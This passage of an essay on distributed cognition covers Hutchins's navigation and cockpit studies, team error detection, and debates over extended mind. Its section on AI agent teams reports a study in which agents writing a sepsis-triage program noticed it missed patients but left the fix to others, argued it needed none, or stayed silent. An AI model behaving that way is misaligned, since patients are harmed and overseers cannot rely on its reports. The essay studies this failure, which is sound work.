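But a big triangle doesn't show whether the mistake is in the sighting, the telephone call, the log or the plotting. The navigators Hutchins watched generally became more anxious as the triangle grew. They also chose their landmarks in advance so that the lines would cross at steep angles. When two lines are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way.

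The same bearing means different things to different members of the team. Seifert and Hutchins observed that a bearing taker can treat it as just three digits, whereas the plotter has to turn it back into a direction. This affects which errors each is likely to notice. It also means that no one has the ship's position in their head while the team is working it out. The bearing takers sight the landmarks, the plotter has the chart, and the position first appears where the pencil lines meet on the chart.

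A different functional system can do the same job. *Piloting*, a chapter from a navigation manual, notes that civilian navigators have fewer people available and often take and plot the bearings themselves. Micronesian navigators worked without charts or compass bearings by tracking how islands near their route lined up with the stars. To compare these traditions, Hutchins used the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, how it represents the information, and what physically carries out the work. Hutchins argued that one description of what navigators compute fits all these traditions, although they represent positions very differently.

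### Two principles, three kinds of distribution

Hollan and colleagues reduced the theory to two principles in 2000. The first is about the boundaries of cognition. A process can be cognitive even if it happens between several people, so a whole bridge or cockpit can be the unit of analysis. Nor is a process cognitive simply because it happens in a brain. The second principle is about mechanisms. Most theories looked for thinking in the manipulation of symbols inside a person's head, but distributed cognition also counts events such as setting a marker or pointing at a chart.

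They expected researchers who followed these principles to find at least three kinds of distribution:

- **Across people.** The bearing taker, the recorder and the plotter each do part of the position fix.
- **Between people and things.** The pilot knows what the markers mean, and the dial keeps them in place.
- **Through time.** The crew sets the markers during a quiet period and relies on them during a busy one. A programmer who writes a rule to let a coding agent's later commands through is doing something similar.

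The third kind can stretch over centuries. Hollan and colleagues describe culture as a process that accumulates partial solutions to common problems, so that people don't have to start from scratch. For example, a chart contains the work of surveyors whom the plotter will never meet. But they add that people who inherit one solution may not see that others are possible.

They present distributed cognition as a way of looking at all thinking, whether by a team or by one person alone. The unit of analysis doesn't always have to be large, and they write that the traditional boundary around one person is sometimes "exactly right".

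It's less clear where a large unit should end. Latour complained that Hutchins treated the landmarks as part of a world outside the system, even though engineers had put some of them on the shore because of the chart. By that reasoning, the unit could include the lighthouse builders. In practice, researchers draw the boundary where it suits their question. That seems reasonable, but two researchers could then study the same ship's bridge and disagree about what belongs to the system.

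### Cognitive ethnography

Hollan and colleagues call their main method cognitive ethnography. Ethnographers spend long periods among the people they study, and cognitive ethnographers do this to find out what people know and how they use it. They interview and survey people and take part in the work, but they rely especially on audio and video recordings, because the theory is about events that may last only a few seconds.

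Rogers and Ellis give an example of such an event from a study by Hutchins and a colleague. After a message from air traffic control, the captain should have said something in response but didn't. The first officer glanced at him. A couple of seconds later the captain glanced back, still silent, and the first officer asked aloud for the information. The silence was informative only because both pilots knew what was supposed to happen next, and a list of the crew's tasks would have missed the exchange.

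Cognitive ethnography requires researchers to know the trade they study. Hutchins had navigated racing yachts. For the cockpit work he held a commercial pilot's certificate, completed the full transition training for the Boeing 747-400 and observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, doubted that anyone who couldn't navigate a ship could have described navigation in such depth. Research like this takes a long time, and it is hard to see how a design team with only a few weeks could do it properly.

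In return, researchers learn things that nobody wrote down. For example, Hollan and colleagues found that pilots routinely switch the weather radar to its test pattern to remind themselves that a fuel transfer is in progress. An engineer who removed the test pattern to simplify the display would unknowingly remove this reminder too.

The method can also explain why a sensible procedure fails. Rogers studied an engineering company where a software fault allowed two people to open the same file at once, which could corrupt it. The manager put up a whiteboard and asked the engineers to write down which file they were using. They understood the risk, but often didn't bother when they needed a file only briefly. Rogers and Ellis explain that signing up was not part of the work itself. The engineers could open a file without looking at the whiteboard, whereas speed bugs are hard to ignore because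 they are on the airspeed dial, which a pilot has to look at anyway.

Ellis's example comes from a hospital that was considering a computer system to replace paper forms for requesting X-rays. The forms were supposed to ask for an examination and describe the patient. But the radiographers who took mobile equipment round the wards normally got their requests by telephone and saw the form only when they reached the patient. They treated it as a pass and took no X-ray without one. They had already decided who should go, and with which machine, from a few details given by telephone and from charts displayed near where the requests came in. A computer version of the form alone would have left out the information they used to plan their work.

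### The airspeed tape

Hollan and colleagues thought aircraft makers had made this kind of mistake. Many newer cockpits replaced the round airspeed dial with a tape, a vertical strip on a screen that shows the current speed and a limited range of speeds around it. The tape is accurate and easy to read, so by the usual standards it should have been at least as good as the dial.

Hutchins argues in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* that the tape took away two things the dial gave pilots. A dial's needle is in a different place at high and low speeds, which pilots can see out of the corner of an eye. A dial also shows the aircraft's whole range of flying speeds. The tape looks much the same at any speed and usually doesn't show the limits. Pilots can still see whether they are above or below a target, but to judge whether they are slow for the aircraft, they have to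 read a number and think about it.

In user-centred design terms, the tape has a small gulf of evaluation for pilots checking how fast they are going, and a larger one for pilots checking whether that is too slow. The designers had apparently worked on the first question, since the obvious purpose of an airspeed indicator is to show speed. Asking pilots wouldn't have solved the problem, because those who disliked the tape couldn't explain why.

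Hutchins contrasts the tape with another digital Boeing display that made a hard task easy, so the fault isn't in digital displays as such. Suppose an aircraft has to descend 10,000 feet before it reaches a point 30 nautical miles ahead. At 360 knots it covers six miles a minute and will get there in five minutes, so it must descend at least 2,000 feet a minute. Pilots of the older DC-10 had to work this out, mostly in their heads. On the newer Boeing aircraft, a green arc on the map shows where the aircraft will reach the altitude the pilot has selected. The pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls between the aircraft and the point. Each pilot has a display showing the arc, so both can check that the descent is working.

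Some independent evidence supports the criticism of tapes. Flying's *Round Dials To Tapes* reports studies suggesting that pilots may prefer tapes but sometimes perform better with dials, especially at holding an altitude, and that changes are harder to notice on a tape. Aviation Week's *Dials Versus Tapes* reports that dials returned to some displays partly because of similar findings. The clearest result concerns altitude, so it supports Hutchins's argument about airspeed only indirectly. Hutchins also mentions a fatal accident that someone had linked to loss of speed awareness with a digital tape, but gives no details, and one accident would be weak evidence.

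### How strong is the evidence?

The cockpit example is better as an explanation than as evidence. Hutchins calls it a "somewhat stylized account". He based it on manuals, flights and recordings of crews in simulators, but left out extended examples of real crews because he didn't know how to make them clear to people who don't fly. He could not name the manuals because their owners considered them proprietary. He also combined details from two aircraft, using the MD-80's procedures and the 757's engineer.

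Crews almost certainly set the markers. Hutchins never saw a crew fail to do it, and a mistake can be fatal. But he doesn't report how many pilots use the salmon bug as a ruler, and he didn't compare crews with and without markers. He also admits that he can't tell how well the pilots remember the speeds, so his claim that the cockpit's memory is "not made primarily of pilot memory" remains a plausible interpretation. Researchers could test it by hiding the markers halfway through a simulated approach. If the pilots carried on without difficulty, they would be relying on their own memories more than Hutchins supposed.

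He also described a procedure that works. Henriqson and colleagues (2011) studied take-off speeds in *How a cockpit calculates its speeds*. They also used documents, flight observations and interviews, but added an analysis of 22 events in which something failed. Failures show which parts of a system the result depends on.

The evidence from ships is more direct. Seifert and Hutchins recorded audio of teams at work on two ships and both audio and video on another, and the conversations in *Cognition in the Wild* come from recordings of real events. However, the recordings cover only a few ships from one navy, and the work has changed since then. *Navigation Processes* describes modern ships on which crews are shrinking as electronic equipment increases, and the navigator is becoming a manager of both.

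Observation cannot answer some questions. Hollan and colleagues report that experienced navigators feel a bearing as a direction from their own bodies. To a navigator facing northeast, a bearing of 135 degrees feels like a direction to the right. This sense seemed to help some of them notice mistakes, but observation could not show how much it mattered, so Hollan and colleagues called for experiments with expert navigators. Hutchins later conceded that *Cognition in the Wild* said almost nothing about how navigators use their bodies and that his approach had "remained oddly disembodied".

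Button had a more basic objection. He admired the account of navigation but thought it would be just as convincing without any of the talk of computation and cognitive systems. If so, the theory adds nothing to good reporting. His objection is fair for much of the ship study, where most of the explanation comes from describing who tells what to whom.

The airspeed tape is the best reply to Button. On one aircraft, the 737-700, Boeing restored the dial's advantages by drawing a copy of the old dial on a screen. Hollan and colleagues argue that designers had to copy the dial because they could not describe its advantages separately from its round shape. A more abstract description, such as "the whole range is always visible" and "the display looks different at different speeds", can apply to a display of any shape. Hutchins used this kind of description to design a new tape that always shows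 the full range, with a box that moves up and down as the speed changes. He built the tape into a prototype for a NASA flight simulator, but his paper gives no measurements of how well pilots flew with it.

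## How do teams catch or miss their own errors?

Teams catch an error when somebody can see it, recognises it as an error and acts on it. Seifert and Hutchins studied this in Navy teams that fix their ship's position from three bearings. They found "surprisingly high rates of error", but the teams detected and corrected virtually all the errors themselves. Someone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected so many errors.

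The researchers give no counts, so readers can't calculate how often the teams went wrong or how many errors got through. Any error that neither the team nor the researchers noticed would also be missing from the data. Hutchins was an experienced navigator and the researchers had recordings to review, so they probably didn't miss many serious errors. But every team they watched did its job satisfactorily, so there is no failing team for comparison.

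### Who catches the errors

Seifert and Hutchins thought errors were inevitable because a navigation team keeps losing experienced people and gaining novices, who can learn to work with the others only by doing it. The team therefore has to train new members while it navigates.

In one case, at noon, with the ship already west of the harbour, a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still get back to harbour by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster objected that the ship couldn't keep going west all the way to that mark.

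To illustrate the mistake with invented numbers, suppose the ship travels at 10 knots and is 10 miles out. The novice's mark is 40 miles from the harbour, so the ship would reach it at 1500 and get home at 1900. The ship needs one hour to return from where it is, which leaves three hours to split between going further out and coming back. It should turn around after another hour and a half, 25 miles from the harbour. The novice had found the furthest point from which the ship could return in four hours, but had forgotten the time it takes to get there. The quartermaster could see this from the marks on the chart.

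Seifert and Hutchins list four things that catching an error requires:

- Access: the person can see or hear the mistake, or some sign of it.
- Knowledge: the person knows how the work should go, or what result to expect.
- Attention: the person is actually comparing the work with that expectation.
- Perspective: the person thinks about the work in a way that makes this kind of mistake noticeable.

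The plotter caught many of the wrong bearings because a bad bearing makes the triangle on the chart bigger. Team members caught other errors by watching or listening to the people around them. They seemed to take responsibility for their own jobs and for every other part of the work they could contribute to.

Overlapping knowledge helped a great deal in catching errors. Novices start with the simplest jobs, which involve collecting data, and later move on to processing it. The bearings move through the team in the same order, so someone who receives a wrong number has usually done the job that produced it and has a good idea of what could have gone wrong. Nobody seems to have planned this, and Seifert and Hutchins point out that other kinds of teams may not have it. A company that hires plotters straight from college, for example, would lose this overlap.

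How much each person can notice also depends on their horizon of observation, the part of the team's work that they can see or hear. A wide horizon gives more people a chance to catch each mistake and lets novices learn from corrections to other people's work. But it also distracts people, and it is of little use to someone who is too busy to pay attention. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that a heavy workload may both increase errors and reduce the attention available for catching them.

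Some ships had a qualified navigator serve as an evaluator, who watched the others to check their work and did none of the calculations. The evaluator could consider whether the position made sense, which nobody else reliably did. But this left one fewer skilled person to do the work, and the evaluator often found errors later than someone doing it could have.

The fourth condition, perspective, is the hardest to design for. Bearing takers often acted as "meter readers" who only passed on the digits, so they missed mistakes they could have recognised. Seifert and Hutchins suggested showing them the full circle of the compass instead of a small part of the scale. But they recognised that people who know roughly what a reading should be may see what they expect, and they knew of no way to measure which effect would be larger.

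### A failed instrument in a harbour

All of this assumes that the team already has a sensible way to divide the work. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a team that suddenly lost its usual one. An engineering breakdown disabled an important navigational instrument as a large ship was entering a harbour, and the team had to find another way to fix the ship's position. The members searched rather chaotically through different ways of doing the calculations and sharing them out, and eventually settled into a stable arrangement. In retrospect, it looked like something a good designer would have produced.

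Hutchins argues that the team's division of mental work arose without design, as people adjusted to what their own part of the job seemed to need, although some of the team's response came from conscious thought. In his phrase, the solution was first "discovered by the organization itself", and the team members may have understood it later, once they were already using it.

As an invented example, suppose the bearing takers can measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To get a bearing for the chart, someone has to add the ship's heading from a magnetic compass and a correction for that compass's error. If the heading is 40°, the correction is 14° and the landmark is 75° to the right of the bow, the bearing is 129°.

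Fixing the ship's position from three landmarks would take six additions, two for each landmark. But the heading and the correction are the same for all three, provided the ship holds its course. The recorder, bored with repeating their sum, writes down 54 and starts passing it to the plotter, who then needs only one addition per landmark. The fix now takes four additions instead of six, shared between two people. The recorder wanted to avoid some arithmetic and the plotter used the number provided, so neither needed to have the whole arrangement in mind.

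A procedure that fixes who does what could stop people from making such adjustments when something breaks. People who are asked afterwards how they coped may also describe the process as tidier than it was, since they may have understood the arrangement only after it worked.

I don't think the case is an argument against planning, though. A chaotic search is risky on a ship entering a harbour, and a rehearsed fallback would have avoided much of it. The case is better evidence for procedures that specify the result the team needs and leave some freedom over how to share the work. It is also only one incident, and it ended well, whereas another team might have searched just as chaotically and run aground. And because a recording only shows what people said, somebody may have seen the pattern and kept quiet.

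### When more communication makes a group worse

Even if a wide horizon helps people catch errors, more communication is not always better for a team. Hutchins came to this "surprising conclusion" in *Cognition in the Wild* using a computer simulation.

The simulation contained a community of connectionist networks, sets of simple units that raise or lower one another's activity. Each network represented one person trying to interpret a situation. In a later model of the same general kind, described in *Studying the Impact of Minority Views in a Computational Model*, Smart gave each simulated agent six units, for "cat", "has fur", "meows", "bird", "has feathers" and "tweets". Links between beliefs that fit together are positive, and links between beliefs that conflict are negative. If an agent gets evidence of feathers, activity spreads to "bird" and then to "tweets", even without evidence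 of tweeting. The bird units also lower the activity of the cat units, so a little evidence of fur may then make no difference.

This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Hutchins's networks had it even when they worked alone. *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), a blog's collection of passages from the book, explains that the interpretation reached by a network working alone depended on how its beliefs were linked, what evidence it received, and which beliefs were active at the start. Networks that differed in any of these were likely to reach different interpretations, so the community as a whole covered more possibilities than any one member.

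Hutchins then let the networks influence each other. He restarted the community repeatedly, making the networks more persuasive each time. With each increase, they moved faster towards the two available interpretations, one group to each. Once there, they hardly responded to new evidence.

A much simpler model than Hutchins's simulation illustrates why this can happen. Three lookouts are trying to decide whether a light ahead is a buoy or a fishing boat, and it is actually a boat. Each keeps a score, positive for "buoy" and negative for "boat". In the first minute, the first lookout sees a misleading flash worth +2, and the others see nothing. After that, each lookout sees evidence worth −1 every minute.

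Each minute, a lookout takes their previous score, adds the new evidence, and adds the other two lookouts' previous scores multiplied by *w*, the strength of communication. The table gives the first lookout's score, then the score of each of the other two.

| Minute | No communication (*w* = 0) | Weak (*w* = 0.25) | Strong (*w* = 1) | Strong, but only from minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
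| 2 | 1, −1 | 1, −0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| 3 | 0, −2 | −0.3, −1.4 | 2, 2 | 0, −2 |
| 4 | −1, −3 | −1.9, −2.8 | 5, 5 | −5, −5 |

Without communication, all three lookouts are right by the fourth minute. With weak communication, the first lookout reaches the right answer a minute earlier. Strong communication from the start makes all three increasingly sure of the wrong answer, even though they have seen nine pieces of evidence for a boat and one flash that suggested a buoy. If the same strong communication starts only after three minutes, they all get the right answer.

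The early talkers go wrong because they count the same flash repeatedly. The first lookout's score influences the other two, and the first lookout then treats their scores as independent support. Once all three have the same score *s*, each lookout's next score is 3*s* − 1, which is larger than *s* whenever *s* is above one half. To change their minds in the fifth minute, each would need to see more than 15 points of evidence against a buoy. None of these lookouts has any confirmation bias when working alone, so all of it comes from how they communicate.

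What they communicate matters too. If they reported each sighting once instead of reporting their conclusions, all three would have a score of 2 after the first minute and −1 after the second, which is better than every column in the table. I think this best reconciles the simulation with the ships. A wide horizon of observation lets people see the evidence and the work, which is different from hearing other people's conclusions. This also explains the worry about bearing takers who know what to expect. A bearing taker who nudges a reading towards the expected value makes the triangle smaller without making the position more accurate.

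Hutchins was cautious about applying the simulation's result to people. He asked whether communication in a real community could ever be rich enough to cause the same effect, and answered "Perhaps". He mentioned a 1982 study in which groups of witnesses to a crime jointly described a suspect. Their descriptions were more complete than individual ones, but had significantly more incorrect and stereotyped details. That is consistent with the simulation, though groups could add false details for other reasons.

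Later simulations suggest that the effect of communication depends heavily on the circumstances. In *Collective Cognition*, Smart, Huynh and colleagues describe a model in which agents judge whether something is true from unreliable sensors and from their neighbours. If the agents trust their neighbours too little, beliefs don't spread, and if they trust them too much, a single neighbour can change an agent's mind. At intermediate levels of trust, many agents can end up just short of the threshold for belief, and then one more reading, no more reliable than those before it, sets off a chain reaction through the whole group.

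In Smart's experiments, five of 20 agents got evidence for a cat and the other fifteen got evidence for a bird. When the evidence was weak on both sides, the minority had the least influence if every agent could communicate with every other. But when the minority had strong evidence and the majority had weak evidence, the minority had the most influence if all the agents could communicate. So open communication can help a majority overrule a minority, but it can also help a few well-informed members correct everyone else.

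### Teams of AI agents

Companies now use teams of AI agents, which could in principle catch mistakes that a single agent would miss. But in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that teams often behaved less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

In the basic team of nine agents, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders couldn't message each other, but all nine agents shared a workspace and could run commands there. The experiments used five models from Anthropic's Claude family, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

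One task was to write a program to select which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which is impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program would have to treat at least 27 of them, and the average cost would be $1,445 even if it treated nobody else. A program that stays within budget can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half the cases. The agents had to decide which goal to give up.

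The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Teams therefore did not consistently do worse with more capable models, and a test of one agent, or of a team on one task, is a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

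Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where people or agents who would act if they were alone fail to act in a group. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents, even though any of a team's nine members could have done them. Some agents noticed the problem but said that someone else should fix it or argued that it didn't need fixing, and others said nothing.

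These three behaviours account statistically for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. On the recommender they account for 16%, which could be chance. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages don't establish cause, because they assigned the arrangements at random but could only observe the behaviours. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with an exact quotation.

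They tried many ways of reorganising the teams. The table shows how much some of them improved the safety score compared with the basic team, averaged across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task (points) | Recommender task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
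| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The project manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work, and every coder received it. Combining the lead and the specification was the most reliable change, although it only partly closed the gap on the recommender, where the lead alone made almost no difference. A lead seems to make testing and fixing more likely, while the specification seems to make agents more cautious in their own parts of the program without making them check the whole.

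Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. A third set of tests, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, gave similar results. With the oldest model, Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the proposals' ethics scores above the single agent's, and adding a specification helped further. Another Claude model scored the proposals.

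Seifert and Hutchins's four conditions explain part of this. The coders had access to the program, which they could run at any time, and presumably had the knowledge to judge it, but they often attended only to their own part. Nine copies of one model may also have less variety of perspective than a navigation team, although the experiments didn't test mixed teams. But some agents met all four conditions and still did nothing. The conditions cover noticing an error, and the ships' crews apparently assumed that whoever noticed one would speak up.

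Like the evaluator on a ship, the safety lead has the job of judging the whole result. The lead has more power because it can repair the work itself. Srinivasan and colleagues don't cite Hutchins, so this is a parallel rather than a case of influence. They take the idea of diffusion of responsibility from research on bystanders in emergencies and from a study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

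A wrong bearing is a mistake that everyone on the bridge wants to correct, whereas a sepsis program that saves money by missing patients could result from a choice between two stated goals. The agents have no sign like the bigger triangle to show that they have chosen badly, so it is more important for somebody to be in charge of the choice. The agents in these experiments were at least all trying to cooperate, and agents that work against their overseers would be a harder problem.

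## Do systems of people and tools really think?

When Hutchins wrote that a cockpit remembers its speeds, he meant it mostly literally. In the last chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*, he also used the idea to criticise classical AI, the attempt to explain and reproduce thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. He argued that its founders had looked at what people do with symbols and tools and attributed all of it to processes inside the head.

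### What is a computer a model of?

Suppose someone multiplies 47 by 36 with pencil and paper. They write down 47 × 6 = 282, write 47 × 30 = 1,410 underneath, and add the two to get 1,692. They only have to multiply single digits and add small numbers. The paper holds the intermediate results, and the columns show which digits to combine next. With enough paper, the same person could multiply numbers of any length, which hardly anyone can do in their head.

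Applied to this example, Hutchins's argument has four steps:

1. People compute by working with symbols outside their heads. Alan Turing's 1936 account of computation started from a person doing this on paper.
2. A computer reproduces what the person and the paper achieve together, but without the person.
3. Cognitive scientists took the computer as a model of the mind, with symbols in its memory and rules for changing them.
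4. They therefore put the paper inside the head.

Hutchins later called this a "fundamental category error". In a passage quoted in Halverson's *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition* (2002), he wrote that the symbol-processing model describes "the operation of a sociocultural system from which the human actor has been removed".

The argument shows only that the conclusion doesn't follow, so people might still have symbols in their heads. Hutchins made no special commitment about what kind of computation goes on inside individuals. He thought that children encounter symbols in the world before using them in their heads, as when someone who learned multiplication on paper later pictures the columns. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, however, cites Hutchins's view that navigators need to represent much less of their surroundings internally than cognitive scientists had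 assumed.

Reviewers disagreed about how radical Hutchins's argument was. In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, Latour pointed out that most anthropologists who disliked cognitive science still accepted its models of abstract reasoning, and only wanted to add the body, emotions and society. Hutchins didn't accept even those models. But Button thought Hutchins had conceded far too much. In Button's view, treating the mind as a computer was already a mistake, and Hutchins extended it by treating a ship's bridge as a computer too.

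### The defence of symbols

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, defended the role of symbols in the head against a wider group of critics in *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993). These critics included Lucy Suchman, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, and their views were labelled "situated action". In different ways, they doubted that internal symbols and plans explain much of everyday behaviour, and they wanted researchers to study people in real situations. The paper appeared two years before Hutchins's book, so it is not a reply to him.

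Vera and Simon defined a symbol broadly, as a pattern that stands for something and that a system can tell apart from other patterns. Seeing a cat may create a symbol for a cat in memory. That symbol gives access to what the system knows about cats and may trigger another symbol for petting one. None of this requires words, consciousness or a plan, so someone who reacts instantly to a changing situation could be using symbols too. Vera and Simon also denied neglecting the environment, arguing that a symbol system constantly takes in information and acts on its surroundings. They said they could "heartily endorse" the demand that designers study how people actually use computers.

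Their main evidence was 35 years of programs that had simulated human thinking and learning on many kinds of task. This evidence is stronger against situated action than against Hutchins, because a program that goes through the same steps as someone solving a problem on paper may be matching the person and the paper together. Their definition is also so broad that it's hard to think of any intelligent behaviour it would exclude.

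Still, Simon's side could probably have accounted for Hutchins's findings. Shalizi's *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a hostile review from 1998, argues that nothing in the ship study conflicts with the orthodox view. A navigation team could just be a special environment for several ordinary problem-solvers, who divide the work to make each part easier. Shalizi also objected that the chart is an external representation belonging to the quartermaster who reads it, not an internal one belonging to the ship. If a group had representations of its own, they would not belong to any single member, just as an idea does not belong to any single neuron. Shalizi found no such case in the book.

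That is a good test, and the chart fails it. But groups can have other properties that their members lack. The three lookouts, for example, together stuck with a wrong answer that each would have dropped alone. This is a good reason to study groups, but Simon could have described it without a group mind, as three problem-solvers who kept counting the same evidence.

### Four separate claims

Much of the disagreement comes from treating distributed cognition as a single claim. The philosopher Blomberg divides it into four claims, which the table puts in plainer words.

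| Claim | What it says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnography | Cognitive scientists know too little about what people use their minds for, and observing everyday work would help | Where thinking happens |
| Computation | A team with its tools computes, and cognitive scientists should study it as a unit | Whether the computing counts as thinking |
| Extended cognition | A person's cognitive processes sometimes include things outside the body | Whether whole teams compute or think |
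| Agency | A team with its tools can itself remember, perceive and reason | Whether each member's mind stays inside the head |

The ethnography claim is the easiest to accept on its own, and Simon could have agreed with it. The first half of the computation claim is also fairly safe, since even critics of distributed cognition accept it. The second half needs its own defence, because it's fair to ask why cognitive scientists should study a navigation team when social scientists already do.

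Blomberg doubts that the extended cognition claim can provide that defence. Even if a bearing taker's thinking includes the telescopic sight, it doesn't follow that the whole team thinks. A team could also think without its members' thinking extending to their tools, because several minds that each stay inside a skull could in principle make up a larger one.

Blomberg therefore concludes that distributed cognition, taken as a theory of human cognition, seems to rest on the agency claim, the most contentious of the four. Hutchins credited the navigation team with perception, memory, self-reflection and even confirmation bias. Mark Perry suggested treating such descriptions as a tool for analysing systems, not as literally true. Hutchins was not entirely consistent, but he rejected the metaphorical reading when he addressed the question directly.

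### The extended mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for extended cognition in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas other people would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Their parity principle, which Blomberg quotes, is roughly that if we would call a process cognitive if it happened in the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside the head.

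"The Extended Mind" mentions Hutchins's research as an example of work that fits its view, but the two theories differ. Otto, the paper's example of a man who uses a notebook as his memory, is still at the centre of his extended mind, while a navigation team may have no centre because nobody on the bridge controls the whole process.

Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, gives the example of a queue. Unlike a crowd, which spreads out in two dimensions, a queue is a line that records the order in which people arrived. When someone leaves, the line no longer records their place. Each person has to know how to see a line of people as a queue, but nobody has to remember the whole order. It would be odd to say that the queue extends any particular person's mind.

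Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who are critics of extended cognition, accept that a navigation team computes but deny that this is cognition. According to Blomberg, they think that all processes with the "mark of the cognitive" happen in brains, though this could have been otherwise. One mark they have proposed is meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A thought presumably has this kind of meaning, whereas a pencil line on a chart means a bearing only because navigators use it that way.

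A defender can reply that nobody has an agreed account of how thoughts get their meaning either. Hutchins himself would draw the boundary of a cognitive system where the interaction between its parts weakens, which is often not at the skin. A bearing taker lining up a landmark interacts very closely with the hairline and scale in the sight, and a moment later the relevant system is a different one. But close interaction between two things doesn't show that they form one mind.

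Robert Rupert's objection is more useful to designers. He argues that researchers can study a person and their surroundings together without claiming that the surroundings are part of the person's mind. They need only accept that people depend heavily on their surroundings to think. Rupert agrees that teams with tools may compute, "of a sort", but sees no explanatory benefit in calling them cognitive. The parity principle doesn't answer this objection, because it is a test for when to apply the word "cognitive" and doesn't show what we would learn by applying it.

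There's also a risk of applying the word "cognitive" so widely that it no longer distinguishes much. The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. By following the rules, the person passes out answers that seem to come from someone who understands Chinese. Searle said that neither the person nor any object in the room understands Chinese, and that putting them together doesn't change this. Katherine Hayles replies in *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (National Humanities Center, 2009) that on Clark's view the whole room can be said to know Chinese, at least in the sense that it behaves as if it does. But Hayles also counts the rule book, the baskets and even the slot in the door as "cognizers".

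Hutchins's 2013 paper avoids this problem by taking a much more modest position than the book, where he had accused a whole science of getting the facts wrong. The paper treats distributed cognition purely as a perspective, which "makes no empirical claims" and which no experiment could prove or disprove. Researchers can still test particular hypotheses within it, such as that some minds extend beyond the brain. On this later view, a cockpit's memory is something researchers see when they choose to look at the cockpit as a whole.

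### Motives and bodies

Activity theory, which grew out of Soviet psychology, also deals with people, tools and culture, but it puts a person and their purposes at the centre. This leads to a different objection to distributed cognition. Halverson quotes a version that other researchers took from Bonnie Nardi: distributed cognition puts people and things on the same level, and so ignores "motive, emotionality and consciousness", and it also ignores the special ability of computers to carry out programs precisely and predictably.

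Halverson, who studied under Hutchins, replies that using the same vocabulary for people and things is a way of following information and doesn't mean they are the same. In one of Halverson's studies, a lender phones a company's personnel hotline to check that someone works there. Joan takes the call and types the employee's name and social security number into a call record. She can't reach the right database from her desk, so she copies the number onto a piece of paper and walks about three metres to a shared terminal. In a few moments the number passes through a voice, a telephone, Joan's memory, a computer record and the paper.

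Halverson treated all of these as places where information is stored, and so could see that the call depended on many memories and that a new system might remove a step at certain points. The approach also works if the company automates the call and Joan no longer takes part. Activity theorists find that case awkward because their analysis is built around a person.

But the analysis can't explain why Joan bothers to check the number. Halverson leaves out emotions and other internal processes unless they show in what people do. This matters less on a Navy ship, where everyone is expected to do their assigned job whatever their mood. In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, Bazerman added that military discipline can't be the whole explanation, since crews on merchant ships and yachts also navigate in teams. The engineers who ignored their manager's whiteboard had the information they needed but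 little motive to sign up.

Hutchins accepted part of this objection from the start. He wrote that people on the bridge are parts of a computing system but that computational terms can't fully describe them. So Nardi's objection is best read as a warning about what the method leaves out. The contrast with computers is weaker now, because a language model doesn't carry out instructions precisely and predictably.

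Hutchins himself came to see the body's absence from his account as a bigger problem. He thought his book had given a "profoundly incomplete" answer to its question of how thinking arises from people's dealings with the world. He went back to his videos of navigators choosing landmarks for the next position fix. Sometimes they just looked at the chart and imagined a line from a landmark to the ship. At other times they swept a finger through the air above the chart, traced the line on the paper, laid the plotting tool roughly in place, or drew the line in pencil.

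Each of these is more definite than the one before. A gesture lets two navigators try out a landmark together without committing to it. Hutchins counted the gesture as part of the thinking, not as a sign of thinking already done in the head. An account that followed only the bearings, from the sight to the log to the chart, would have included the pencil line but missed the rest.

In later work in a Boeing 787 simulator, Hutchins and his colleagues also tracked where both pilots were looking. While the first officer read the next point on the route from a chart, the captain was already looking at the blank space on the computer where it had to go. This is a few seconds from one crew, so it can't show how common the pattern is, but a recording of either pilot alone would have missed it.

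### Language models as cultural technologies

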